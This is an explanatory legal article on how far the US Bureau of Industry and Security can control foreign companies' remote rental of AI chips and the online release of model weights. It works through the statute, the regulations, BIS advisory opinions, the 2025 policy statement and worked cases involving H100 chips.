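# The Bureau of Industry and Security's authority over cloud computing and openly released AI models

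## What US export controls cover, and the two channels in question

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, controls exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. It decides which of these exports need a license and penalizes companies that ship without a required one. Since October 2022 it has used these powers to keep the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) away from China.

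Two routes to AI capability fit awkwardly into that system. A foreign company can rent chips over the internet and train a model on them without owning any, and an American developer can post a finished model online for anyone to download. Lawyers disagree about how far BIS can control either route under current law, and BIS changed the relevant rules several times in 2025 and 2026. The latest change, in November 2026, concerns data centers abroad. According to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to keep companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

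### The statute and the regulations

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) draws most of its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it writes and can amend. Much of the legal argument depends on the difference between the authority ECRA grants and how much of it BIS has used so far in the EAR. BIS acknowledges this difference in Part 734 of the regulations, *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, which covers only "the extent to which such legal authority has been exercised". Where the EAR leave a gap, BIS may have unused power to close it with a new rule, or Congress may never have granted that power, in which case only Congress can close the gap.

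*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) distinguishes BIS's role from those of two other agencies. The State Department licenses weapons exports, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control runs sanctions, and BIS deals with "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. Commercial AI chips and models mostly fall to BIS for that reason. Cremean adds that US controls on AI had until then applied mainly to hardware, and that the few controls on AI software were narrow.

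The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter, which holds the text of ECRA, includes a policy statement directing the government to use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only to the extent necessary. The same passage provides for controls on the movement of items and on "specific activities of United States persons, wherever located". A US person is an American citizen or permanent resident, a company organized under US law, or anyone who is in the United States. A US-person control can bind an American engineer or cloud company even when no controlled item moves. As of August 2026, the EAR applied such controls to a short list of purposes, including nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and certain military-intelligence uses.

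### What "item" and "export" mean

Most of the EAR, however, rely on two terms defined by statute, "item" and "export". The U.S. Code defines an item as "a commodity, software, or technology". Technology includes information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, such as a chip's design files or the recipe for a manufacturing step. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* defines a commodity as any article, material or supply except technology and software. The definition of an item does not mention services, and BIS's advisory opinions on cloud computing start from that omission.

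The statutory definition of "export" has two parts. The first includes "the shipment or transmission of the item out of the United States" in any manner, so emailing a controlled design file to Munich is an export, just as mailing a machine there is. The second covers the "release or transfer of technology or source code" to a foreign person inside the United States, which export lawyers call a deemed export. If a Chinese engineer on a work visa in California reads controlled source code on a colleague's screen, the law treats the code as exported to China.

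The EAR narrow the second limb slightly, applying it to technology and source code, the human-readable form of a program, "but not object code", the compiled form that a machine runs. Under the regulations, a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in an oral or written exchange. Using an item without learning anything controlled about it does not meet that definition. However, someone who hands over a decryption key or network access code, knowing that this will release controlled technology or software, needs the same authorization as for sending the technology or software itself.

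The EAR also cover reexports and in-country transfers, which occur after an item has left the United States. A reexport means sending an item from one foreign country to another, or releasing technology or source code abroad to a foreign person from a country other than the one where the release occurs. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. If a Malaysian company buys American servers for weather forecasting and then sells them to another company in Malaysia, or uses them for something else, BIS can regulate the change even if the servers don't move.

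The statute and the regulation also define "export" with different verbs. In ECRA, "export" *includes* the two limbs, while in the EAR it *means* a set of listed acts, beginning with an "actual shipment or transmission" out of the country. "Includes" leaves room to argue that Congress allowed BIS to treat other acts as exports too, but for now BIS has limited its own definition to the listed acts.

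### The questions an exporter asks

Suppose a company in Texas has a buyer abroad for a server full of AI chips. Its export manager works through a series of questions, and most disputes about cloud computing and open models are about the question at which the manager can stop.

The first question is whether an item is "subject to the EAR", that is, covered by BIS's regulations. The regulations cover every item in the United States, even a pencil, and every US-origin item wherever it is. They also cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimum share of controlled US content. The minimum is usually 25 percent of the goods' value, or 10 percent if they are going to a few heavily embargoed countries, and for some sensitive goods any amount is enough. The regulations exclude some things, including items that another agency controls exclusively and most information and software that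 somebody has already "published". The debate about open models depends on the exclusion for published material. Being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean that an item needs a license, and a pencil almost never does.

The foreign direct product rule governs foreign-made chips. It makes an item produced abroad subject to the EAR if the item is the direct product of specified technology or software, or comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product, and if it also meets the rule's conditions on destination, use or user. For advanced AI chips, any destination in the world meets the destination condition, so a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes with American tools can fall under BIS's rules without ever entering the United States.

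Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The first digit shows which of ten categories the entry belongs to, and the letter after it shows which of five groups. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment, assemblies and components. The corresponding entry for computers is 4A090, and a set of entries ending in ".z" covers advanced computing products classified mainly elsewhere on the list, for instance because of their encryption. An item that is subject to the EAR but has no entry is labeled EAR99 and usually needs no license.

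Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, also briefly had an entry. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created ECCN 4E091, in the technology group (E), for the weights of certain advanced closed models. The entry was part of its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. A companion provision covered weights made abroad if they were produced by a "plant" containing controlled chips, in effect treating a data center as a factory and the model as its output. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the scheme. It formally repealed the scheme in its interim final rule of November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), where it also stated that it had never enforced it. (An interim final rule takes effect at once while the agency collects comments.)

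After finding the ECCN, the manager looks up the destination. The EAR sort countries into groups, and the most important one here is Country Group D:5. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes it as the countries under a US arms embargo, including China (and Hong Kong as part of it). Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules name it separately.

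Then the manager asks who will use the item. BIS publishes an Entity List of foreign companies and organizations, and even ordinary exports to them can require a license. For advanced chips, BIS also asks where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, so it treats the Singapore office of a Shanghai company as a Chinese buyer.

An item's end use can also trigger a license requirement, so the same chip may need a license for one customer but not for another in the same city. These end-use controls depend on what the exporter knows. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the item will be put to a restricted use, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by choosing not to ask.

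If any of these answers calls for a license, the manager checks whether a license exception applies. License exceptions are standing permissions for defined situations, each with its own conditions. If none applies, the company applies for a license, and its chances depend on BIS's review policy for that kind of case. BIS normally denies applications under a "presumption of denial" but may approve them under "case-by-case review." The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, though they still require a license.

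### What happens on a rented server

A neural network is mostly a long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A language model starts with random weights. The training program feeds it a batch of text, has it predict each next word or word fragment, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. The program repeats this many times. When training ends, the developer has a file of numbers. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

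Few developers own enough chips for this, so many rent them through an arrangement called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Typically, the cloud provider owns the building, the chips and the software that divides the machines among customers. The customer gets a login and control over either a whole server or a walled-off share of one, called a virtual machine. The customer can work from anywhere in the world. It uploads its training data and training program, or has the server fetch them from elsewhere, and starts the job. The chips run for days or months, and the program saves copies of the weights along the way in case something fails. When the job ends, the customer downloads the weights, or leaves them in place and lets its own users query the model there.

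The customer can install software, read and change its own files, and run any calculation on the chips. It uses the chip maker's drivers and libraries on the rented machine, usually as object code. It cannot physically handle the chip, and an ordinary rental does not reveal how to design or manufacture one. The provider knows what it bills for and how heavily the machines are used, but it may know little about what the customer is training. The customer sends in data and code and gets back weights or a finished model's answers, while the hardware stays where it is.

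IaaS differs from software as a service (SaaS), in which the customer uses a finished program, such as a chatbot, that the provider runs. The law firm Baker McKenzie gives both as examples of remote access, which means using an item over a network from a different location. IaaS matters more for export control because the renter ends up with its own model.

To post a model's weights, the developer uploads them to a public website. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, retrain it for other purposes and pass copies on. The developer can take the page down later but cannot recall the copies.

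### Measuring computing power

BIS needs a number to say which chips are powerful enough to control, and since 2023 that number has been total processing performance (TPP). The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) contains the rule of that October which replaced the old technical criteria in 3A090 with two simpler paragraphs, .a and .b. The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

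MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, a step that training repeats. The formula includes a 2 because engineers conventionally count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is how many bits each number takes up. 16-bit numbers are more precise than 8-bit numbers but slower to process.

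The fastest original version of Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. With 8-bit numbers the chip runs about twice as fast, and its TPP is nearly the same. The October 2023 rule put chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more in paragraph .a, along with some smaller chips that have high performance for their area. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

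TPP can also be added up across chips to measure a whole data center's computing power. The November 2026 rule does this to define a "significant" amount of rented computing power, which according to Morrison Foerster is more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. That is about 760 H100s.

### Four cases

The four cases below use the H100 and an imaginary company headquartered in Shanghai, which rents in its own name. This matters because, under ECRA's definitions, a subsidiary incorporated in Delaware would be a US person rather than a foreign person, whoever owned it. In the Virginia case, the finished weights are stored on a machine in the United States before they leave the country, so the download raises a question separate from the rental.

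| Case | What crosses a border | Legal question |
|---|---|---|
| A US seller ships an H100 to Shanghai | The chip | Does the seller need a license, and under what policy does BIS review the application? |
| The Shanghai company rents H100s in a Malaysian data center | The chips, earlier, on their way to Malaysia; then data in and weights out | Can BIS control the rental through conditions on the export, reexport or in-country transfer of the chips? |
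| The same company rents H100s in Virginia | Data in, weights out; the chips stay in the United States | Is the rental an export of anything, is the download of the weights one, and if neither is, can BIS regulate the provider's conduct as a US person? |
| A US laboratory posts a model's weights online | Copies of the weights, to anyone who downloads them | Are the weights "published" and so outside the EAR, and could BIS bring them back in? |

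## The view that renting computing power is not an export

BIS took the position in 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, and law firms that advise cloud companies have generally read the rules the same way since. An export requires sending an item somewhere or revealing technology. A customer who rents an H100 gets a service, the use of a machine for some hours. The machine stays in its rack, and no one reveals technology to the customer. On this view, the Shanghai company in the Virginia case can rent thousands of chips without an export license, although a seller would need a license to ship it even one.

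### The case from the text

ECRA and the EAR control commodities, software and technology. Other US controls explicitly cover services, which makes it harder to treat the omission of services from ECRA and the EAR as an oversight. The State Department's arms regulations apply to "defense articles and defense services", as the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledges in Part 734 when it describes that department's jurisdiction. Treasury's sanctions can also restrict services. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2012) told clients in a presentation that Treasury would likely object if a US cloud provider served a blocked person or a customer in a country such as Syria. An American provider may therefore have to turn away a sanctioned company because of Treasury's rules, even though renting to it would not export a chip.

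Under Part 734, a person in the United States also exports a spacecraft by transferring "registration, control, or ownership" of it to certain foreigners, even if the craft does not move. BIS wrote this clause only for spacecraft. It would not have needed the clause if transferring control of any item already counted as an export, and renting out a chip involves much less than transferring ownership of it.

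### The 2009 opinion

An advisory opinion is BIS's written reply to someone who asks how the EAR apply to a particular set of facts. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2011), an unnamed cloud provider requested the first one on cloud computing. The provider's October 2008 letter described companies that let customers store data or run "pre-determined programs" on data they supplied. Customers downloaded software to connect, most of it open source, and the provider could not see which applications they ran.

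The provider asked whether such a service was subject to the EAR if it transferred no controlled software or technology to the user. In an advisory opinion of January 13, 2009, BIS said it was not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. However, if the provider sends the customer software that is not publicly available, it exports that software. Manuals, instructions or consulting that teach the customer how to use the service are also subject to the EAR, as technology, unless they are public.

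BIS wrote that the provider therefore does not have to ask about a customer's nationality. But a US provider still needs a license under the US-person controls if it knows its service will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work, even though the service itself is not subject to the EAR.

The provider also asked about License Exception APP, a standing permission to export certain high-performance computers. Its conditions barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using those computers "either physically or computationally". The provider argued that nobody could apply this condition to a cloud that constantly shifts jobs between machines. BIS agreed for cases where a customer might be using several systems at once and nobody could tell which. In other cases, it wrote, the condition would still bind a cloud company that had received a computer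 under the exception.

This answer is less convincing today than the main one, because an AI developer often rents a cluster reserved for its own use, and the provider then knows exactly which machines the customer is on. The exchange also shows that BIS was restricting remote use long before large language models existed, though only as a condition on exported computers. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers similarly works through the export, reexport or transfer of the chips.

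BIS ended by warning that the provider might need a license from Treasury for some destinations or persons, and that any departure from the facts in its letter might change its obligations. The letter's phrase "pre-determined programs" does not obviously cover a customer's own training code. Still, BIS based its reasoning on what the provider sends to the customer, which does not depend on who wrote the program.

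### The 2011 and 2014 opinions

A cloud company's staff can often see what customers store. If an administrator in California is a foreign national and a customer's files contain controlled technology, the administrator's access looks like a deemed export. BIS addressed this in an opinion dated January 11, 2011, listed in its *Advisory Opinions* index as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports". As quoted in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), BIS reasoned that the provider is not an exporter, and so makes no deemed export when a foreign administrator monitors or screens "user-generated technology". The provider therefore needs no license for that employee. The opinion concerned customers' material, so it does not cover a provider that shows the same employee its own controlled designs.

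Clif Burns, the trade lawyer who wrote the blog post, thought BIS had the logic backwards. On his reading, a company makes a deemed export whenever it lets a foreigner see controlled technology, whether or not it is an exporter in the ordinary sense, which is why the law says "deemed". The text of the EAR supports him, since its definition of a deemed export does not first require whoever releases the technology to be an exporter. But his criticism does little to weaken the 2009 answer on computing capacity, because an ordinary rental reveals no controlled technology to anyone.

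BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) comes closest to the Virginia case because it deals expressly with "the foreign user of a U.S. server". The company that requested the opinion ran, or planned to run, an online store whose customers used software on the store's servers without downloading it. The company asked whether the 2009 reasoning applied. It needed a license to send certain encryption software to government users in some countries, and it also asked whether those users needed one merely to use the software on the server.

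BIS replied in 2014 that there was "no basis for a license requirement", because the user sends in data and gets processed data back while the software stays where it is, so no software is exported. BIS applied the same reasoning to servers abroad. A company could export the encryption software to most countries for a non-government operator to set up a storefront there, and later use by government customers would not be a reexport. BIS thus accepted that a customer might remotely use software that it would need a license to receive.

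BIS qualified the opinion in a way that matters a great deal for AI training, writing that "there may be export of technology in this context" even though no software moves. A commentary in the National Law Review also made this point and added that some cloud platforms load software into the memory of the customer's computer to speed up the service, and that this is a transmission of software like any other. Morgan Lewis (2014) likewise warned that common practices among cloud companies could bring a service under the rules without the company realizing it.

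### Customers who move controlled data

The three opinions mostly protect providers. When controlled data moves, the customer is usually still responsible. If an American engineer saves a controlled design to a server in Ireland, she has exported it, just as if she had emailed it there. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this the most straightforward cloud case for that reason. Nixon Peabody complained that the opinions covered few situations and left the burden of compliance on users. Users could not always comply easily, because they may not know where their files are. Villasenor (2011) observed in *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing* that cloud resources are "often physically dispersed".

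BIS gave users some relief in 2016 with a rule on encrypted data, section 734.18 of the EAR. Under it, sending or storing technology or software is not an export if the material meets four conditions:

- it is unclassified;
- it stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party gets the means to decrypt it;
- the encryption meets a specified US government standard or is at least as effective;
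- nobody intentionally stores it in a Country Group D:5 country, which includes China.

Data that only passes through such a country on the internet does not count as stored there. The sender and the recipient can be the same person, so the engineer can back up her design in Ireland and retrieve it later without a license. Giving a colleague in Dublin the decryption key would still require the same authorization as sending him the design. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes the rule as a safe harbor that lets companies keep data on servers around the world.

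The rule suits storage better than training. A chip ordinarily has to process decrypted data, so a training job interrupts the encryption unless the server is within the customer's protected boundary. In any case, the rule would not help the Shanghai company bring its weights home, because saving the file in Shanghai would mean intentionally storing it in a D:5 country.

### The rental in Virginia, step by step

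Suppose the provider owns the H100s, and the Shanghai company opens an account from its offices in China. The chips are subject to the EAR, like every item in the United States. But the license requirement for advanced chips applies when someone exports, reexports or transfers them, and nobody does so in this case.

The chips stay in the United States, so there is no ordinary export. There is no deemed export either, because that concept applies only to technology and source code, and a chip is a commodity. The rules on in-country transfers, which let BIS regulate a Malaysian data center that takes on a new customer, apply only outside the United States.

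The provider then sends the customer a login, which might count as an export under a provision BIS added to the EAR in December 2024. "Software keys" that let someone use software or hardware now have the same classification as the software or hardware itself, so sending one abroad can require the same license. Read broadly, this might include a password for a rented H100. But the regulation calls these keys "software license keys", which suggests the codes that vendors sell to activate a product rather than account credentials, and it does not mention cloud logins. The broad reading would also turn a great many ordinary cloud accounts into exports, and it seems unlikely that BIS intended so large a change in a paragraph about license keys.

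Next the customer uploads its data and training program, which enter the United States rather than leave it. The customer then runs the chip maker's drivers and libraries on the server. Under the 2014 opinion, using them there does not export them, and as long as they are object code, letting a foreigner use them is not a deemed export either. There is an export if the customer downloads controlled libraries or reads controlled source code. There can also be one if the provider's engineers help tune the training run, because non-public technical assistance can count as technology. A customer that needs only computing power can do without the downloads, the source code and the engineers' help.

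### The weights that go home

A customer who trains a model on rented servers in Virginia may then want to move the trained weights to Shanghai. Accounts of the rental view tend to leave out this transfer, perhaps because the 2009 opinion concludes that the provider is not responsible for what the customer takes out. That conclusion concerns only the provider, and in the same passage BIS described a user who might "export data resulting from use of the computational capacity", a description that fits trained weights.

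The download sends the file out of the United States, so it is an export if the weights are an item. This holds even though the customer created the file, owns it and is sending it to itself. Foreign ownership does not keep the weights outside the EAR either, since the regulations apply to all items in the United States.

It is not entirely clear whether weights are an item under the EAR. A file containing only weights does not fit easily into the EAR's definition of software, which refers to programs, because the file holds numbers that a separate program reads. Technology is the better fit, since it includes information necessary to use an item, and nobody can run the trained model without its weights. BIS evidently took this view in January 2025, when it put ECCN 4E091, the entry for weights, in the technology group. Removing that entry in November 2026 took weights off the control list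 but did not change the definition of technology.

A lawyer for the customer could still argue that the weights are only information. Under Part 734, information that does not meet the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR. It is safer to assume that the weights are an item, particularly because customers often download them with the code that runs them, and that code is software under any reading.

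If the weights are an item and no ECCN describes them, they are EAR99. Most exports of EAR99 items to China need no license, so the Shanghai company can normally transfer its model there without one. Some models may not be EAR99, however, because many entries on the control list are defined by function. A network trained to operate a listed machine, for example, could fall under the entry for that machine's software.

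Even EAR99 weights sometimes need a license, usually because the destination is embargoed, the recipient's Entity List listing covers all items subject to the EAR, or the exporter knows that the recipient will use the weights for a prohibited purpose such as nuclear weapons or certain military intelligence work. If the Shanghai company were on the Entity List with a restriction on all items, it could still rent the chips under the opinions' reasoning, but it would need a license to download the model it had trained on them.

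It is unclear who would apply for that license. In 2009 BIS explained that an exporter is a person in the United States with the authority to control the sending of an item abroad, and that whoever gets the main benefit of the transaction has this authority. A foreign customer who takes out its results gets that benefit, so the provider is not the exporter. But BIS added that the customer "cannot be the exporter" either, because it is not in the United States. The export therefore has no exporter unless the provider or someone else in the country acts as the customer's agent, and BIS did not explain who should then seek a license.

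The customer can also avoid the problem by leaving the weights in Virginia and querying the model from Shanghai, so that only the model's answers cross the border. Under the reasoning of the 2014 opinion, the model itself has not been exported, although an answer that contained controlled technology could still be an export.

### Who holds the view, and what the opinions are worth

Law firms have repeated BIS's position for more than a decade. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) wrote that the 2009 opinion found cloud services are not subject to US export control. The compliance site Learn Export Compliance, in *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, wrote that the 2014 opinion completed the explanation of how providers can serve foreign customers without export authorization. Cloud companies have a commercial interest in the same reading. Latham & Watkins credits the 2014 opinion with letting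 the software-as-a-service industry grow quickly, because providers did not have to treat each customer interaction as a possible export.

The view survived the November 2026 rule, at least for servers in the United States. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concluded that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's old position without entirely overturning it. Wiley says that before the rule, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the hardware would have required a license. BIS may no longer agree that this was the law. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of earlier AI data centers that served Chinese companies remotely.

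That a law firm can contest BIS's account of the past suggests that the advisory opinions are not firm commitments. They are letters to particular companies about particular facts, and BIS issued them without the public comment that normally accompanies a regulation. Morgan Lewis advised in 2012 that the guidance applied only to the facts discussed. Under Part 734, nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is "subject to the EAR". Read literally, this rule does not stop a provider from citing an opinion to show that its service is *not* subject to the EAR, but an opinion is weak support for a claim that BIS has bound itself.

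The opinions still give providers some protection in practice. A provider that BIS accused of exporting by renting out servers could cite BIS's published reasoning to argue that it had no fair warning. That defense is strongest for conduct that matches what the opinions describe and occurred before BIS announced a change. It would not prevent BIS from adopting a different rule for the future, if ECRA allows one.

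### The loophole objection

Critics of the view say it defeats the purpose of the chip controls. The United States keeps advanced chips from China because of what people can compute with them, and a renter can do the same computing as an owner. When BIS wrote the opinions, it was answering questions about data storage, network administrators and online software stores, not about a foreign developer using thousands of AI chips. Latham & Watkins note that the controls that began in 2022 stopped physical shipments to countries of concern but generally did not restrict remote use of the same chips when they were located in the United States or in other countries that could receive them without a license.

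This is hard to answer as a complaint about policy, because the finished weights are just as useful to the developer wherever it trained them. Unlike an owner, though, a renter can be cut off by the provider and cannot take the chip apart or resell it.

Defenders of the view reply that a gap in policy does not give BIS the legal authority to fill it. BIS can enforce only the rules it has written, and it can write only the rules that Congress has authorized. Some of the people who most want the gap closed agree that BIS lacks this authority under present law. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced a bill to regulate remote access in December 2025, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors train models by accessing advanced chips. McCormick has reason to stress the need for his own bill, so his statement is weak evidence of what ECRA means, but it is better evidence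 that the rental view is not just a convenient position for cloud companies.

The reply is strongest as a claim about the EAR as they stand. It is weaker as a claim about ECRA, because when BIS wrote the spacecraft clause it evidently believed that it could define a transfer of control as an export even when nothing moves. BIS might try to write a similar clause for chips. It could argue that ECRA allows this, since the statute's definition of an export "includes" shipment and transmission and so may cover other things. Defenders would answer that a customer with a temporary login does not control a chip in the way that a new operator controls a satellite. The advisory opinions are little help on this point, because BIS wrote all three before Congress passed ECRA in 2018.

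## The view that existing rules already limit some cloud services

Even if renting out a server is not an export, BIS can stop an American company from doing it for some customers. ECRA lets BIS regulate certain activities of US persons as well as the items they send abroad, and the regulation that uses this power, section 744.6 of the EAR, expressly covers services. On this view, a US cloud provider already needs a license for some rentals, depending on whom the service helps and what the provider knows. BIS held in its 2009 advisory opinion both that a rental exports nothing and that some rentals are restricted anyway. The disagreement is over how many rentals this power covers.

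### What Congress authorized

BIS's power to restrict Americans' activities predates cloud computing. According to its proposed rule *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), BIS began in 1991 to restrict what Americans could do to help foreign nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons programs. ECRA wrote these controls into statute in 2018 and extended them to "foreign military intelligence services".

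In December 2022 Congress changed that phrase to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services". The 2018 wording let BIS control American help to a foreign army's intelligence branch, and the change extended that authority to the rest of the army, civilian spy agencies and internal security forces.

BIS has put only part of the statutory list into its regulations. The table compares that list with section 744.6 as it stood on August 13, 2026, according to *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

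| Activity that ECRA lets BIS control | Does section 744.6 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive devices | Yes, except in a list of exempt countries |
| Missiles | Yes, for countries of missile concern (including China) and Cuba |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes, worldwide |
| Whole plants for chemical weapons precursors | Yes, outside the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their chemical and biological export controls |
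| Foreign maritime nuclear projects | No |
| Foreign military intelligence services | Yes, in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and the countries in Country Groups E:1 and E:2 |
| Other foreign military services | No |
| Civilian intelligence services and security services | No |

In July 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have filled much of the gap. It would have required licenses for American support to a wider set of military customers, to military production and to intelligence services outside the armed forces. BIS also planned a separate rule on security services. Two years later, section 744.6 contained none of these changes. A Chinese company that trains supply models for an ordinary army unit therefore falls within the power Congress granted in 2022, but not within the US-person rule as of August 2026. In November 2026 BIS used section number 744.24, which it had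 set aside for intelligence services, for its new rule on overseas data centers.

### What counts as support

Section 744.6 forbids a US person to "support" any of the covered purposes without a license. Three of the four parts of the definition cover moving foreign goods or other items not subject to the EAR, or helping someone else move them. The fourth covers performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" a covered purpose or organization. Its examples include storing, using, loaning, servicing and financing. A cloud rental is a contract for a service, so it fits the fourth part whether or not a chip or a program has crossed a border.

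This is a lower bar than BIS applied to cloud providers in 2009, when it asked whether a provider knew its service would "directly assist" a weapons program. BIS dropped that phrase in a rule, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021), because ECRA authorizes controls on activities that "may support" such programs. The same rule added military intelligence to section 744.6. BIS acknowledged that the part of ECRA directing it to require licenses from US persons did not mention military intelligence. It relied instead on another part, which directs the president to control such activities, and on its general power to carry out the statute. This authority is less direct than the authority for the weapons controls, though each step has a basis in the statute's text.

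The 2024 proposal also offers modest evidence that "support" includes cloud services. BIS proposed to exclude several kinds of routine work, including clerical services and, for the new military and intelligence controls, the ordinary business of shipping lines and air carriers. It reasoned that carriers generally do not arrange the sales behind the goods they move. A cloud provider could similarly argue that it does not arrange its customers' projects, but BIS did not propose an exclusion for cloud providers. The evidence is limited because the proposal was mainly about physical goods.

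Another proposed exclusion might help some providers. BIS wrote that its longstanding policy was not to apply the US-person controls to activities related to material outside the EAR, such as published software. A customer that rents servers to retrain a published model might invoke this policy, but the argument is risky because the rented chips are subject to the EAR.

When section 744.6 requires a license, the provider is unlikely to get it. BIS denies applications for activities that would materially contribute to a weapons program, and it reviews those involving military intelligence with a presumption of denial. If another agency already prohibits or licenses the activity, as Treasury does for many sanctioned customers, the provider deals with that agency instead of BIS.

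### What counts as knowledge

The word "know" considerably narrows the definition of support. A provider does not violate section 744.6 just because a customer turns out to be working on missiles. However, awareness of a high probability of such work is enough, as it is for a seller of chips. BIS can infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard of facts or willful avoidance of them. For example, a provider risks violating the section if it reads a customer's press release about a missile contract and rents to the customer anyway.

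Section 744.6 is less clear about what a provider must know. It is enough to know that the service "may" assist or benefit a covered purpose. Read literally, this could cover almost any large rental to a Chinese technology company, since most computing skills have some military use. A provider would answer that everyone knows this about every customer, and that Congress would not have listed specific purposes if it had meant to cover them all. BIS took a narrower approach when it applied the rule to AI training in 2025.

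### The May 2025 policy statement

On May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would abandon the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS issued a two-page *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It described the statement as an update to its earlier advisory opinions. BIS said it had determined that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence work in China and the other D:5 countries, or in Macau. It then named three kinds of transaction that may need a license:

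- exporting, reexporting or transferring advanced chips to any party, such as a foreign IaaS provider, while knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for or on behalf of a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau;
- changing the end use or end user of chips that a provider already has, with the same knowledge about the new user;
- providing any support, contract, service or employment as a US person, while knowing that it will be used for such training or may assist it.

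The third of these applies to the provider in Virginia, wherever the servers are. It also applies to an American engineer who works for a Malaysian data center. The Malaysian company is usually not a US person, so BIS regulates it through controls on the chips.

BIS limited all three items on the list to cases where the party has knowledge that the model "will be used" for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The license requirement therefore depends on what the provider knows about the model's purpose as well as about the customer. An American company does not need a license under these items just because the customer it helps to train a model is headquartered in China.

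"Will be used" is also stricter than "may assist or benefit", the wording of section 744.6. The regulation is the binding text, and BIS could try to enforce it as written. But a provider accused of helping with a model that had only a possible military use could reply that BIS had told the industry to look for a more definite military use.

BIS also warned that it may put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models that "could support" the restricted purposes for a Chinese company, even if the foreign company has broken no rule. A provider in Singapore that needs a steady supply of American chips has a strong reason to avoid being listed, even if its lawyers think BIS lacks jurisdiction.

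Law firms told clients to take the statement seriously but noted its limited legal status. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that the guidance BIS issued that day is not regulation, but says it sets new standards for what BIS expects companies to know and check. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* suggests reading "for or on behalf of" as "directly or indirectly". On that reading, a Chinese company could not avoid the rule by having its Delaware subsidiary sign the contract. Using the subsidiary would help little even without that reading, because section 744.6 depends on who benefits and also binds the subsidiary as a US person.

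### Red flags for sellers and for providers

In export control, a red flag is a warning sign that a company should look into before going ahead. The policy statement lists none and refers companies to other guidance, including BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which came out the same day and lists eleven.

Most of them describe a suspicious buyer of hardware. The buyer may have bought no advanced chips before the October 2022 controls, or have bought far more since. It may have almost no presence online, or a website that differs between its English and other versions. It may give a home address for a large order, the address of a law office or virtual office, or an address it shares with a company on a US restricted-party list. It may decline to say where the chips will go or where its parent company is based, or it may be in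 a country for which the chips need a license. The chips may be going to a freight forwarder or another business with no use for them. The data center may be unable to confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run them.

The eleventh flag is the only one about cloud customers. It applies when a buyer that provides IaaS "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China. BIS also recommends that sellers get written assurance from such buyers that they are not giving Chinese companies access to the chips for AI training, and look more closely at data centers of 10 megawatts or more. All this advice is for chip sellers. The provider in Virginia can guess from it what BIS finds suspicious, but BIS gives it no list of warning signs to look for in its own customers.

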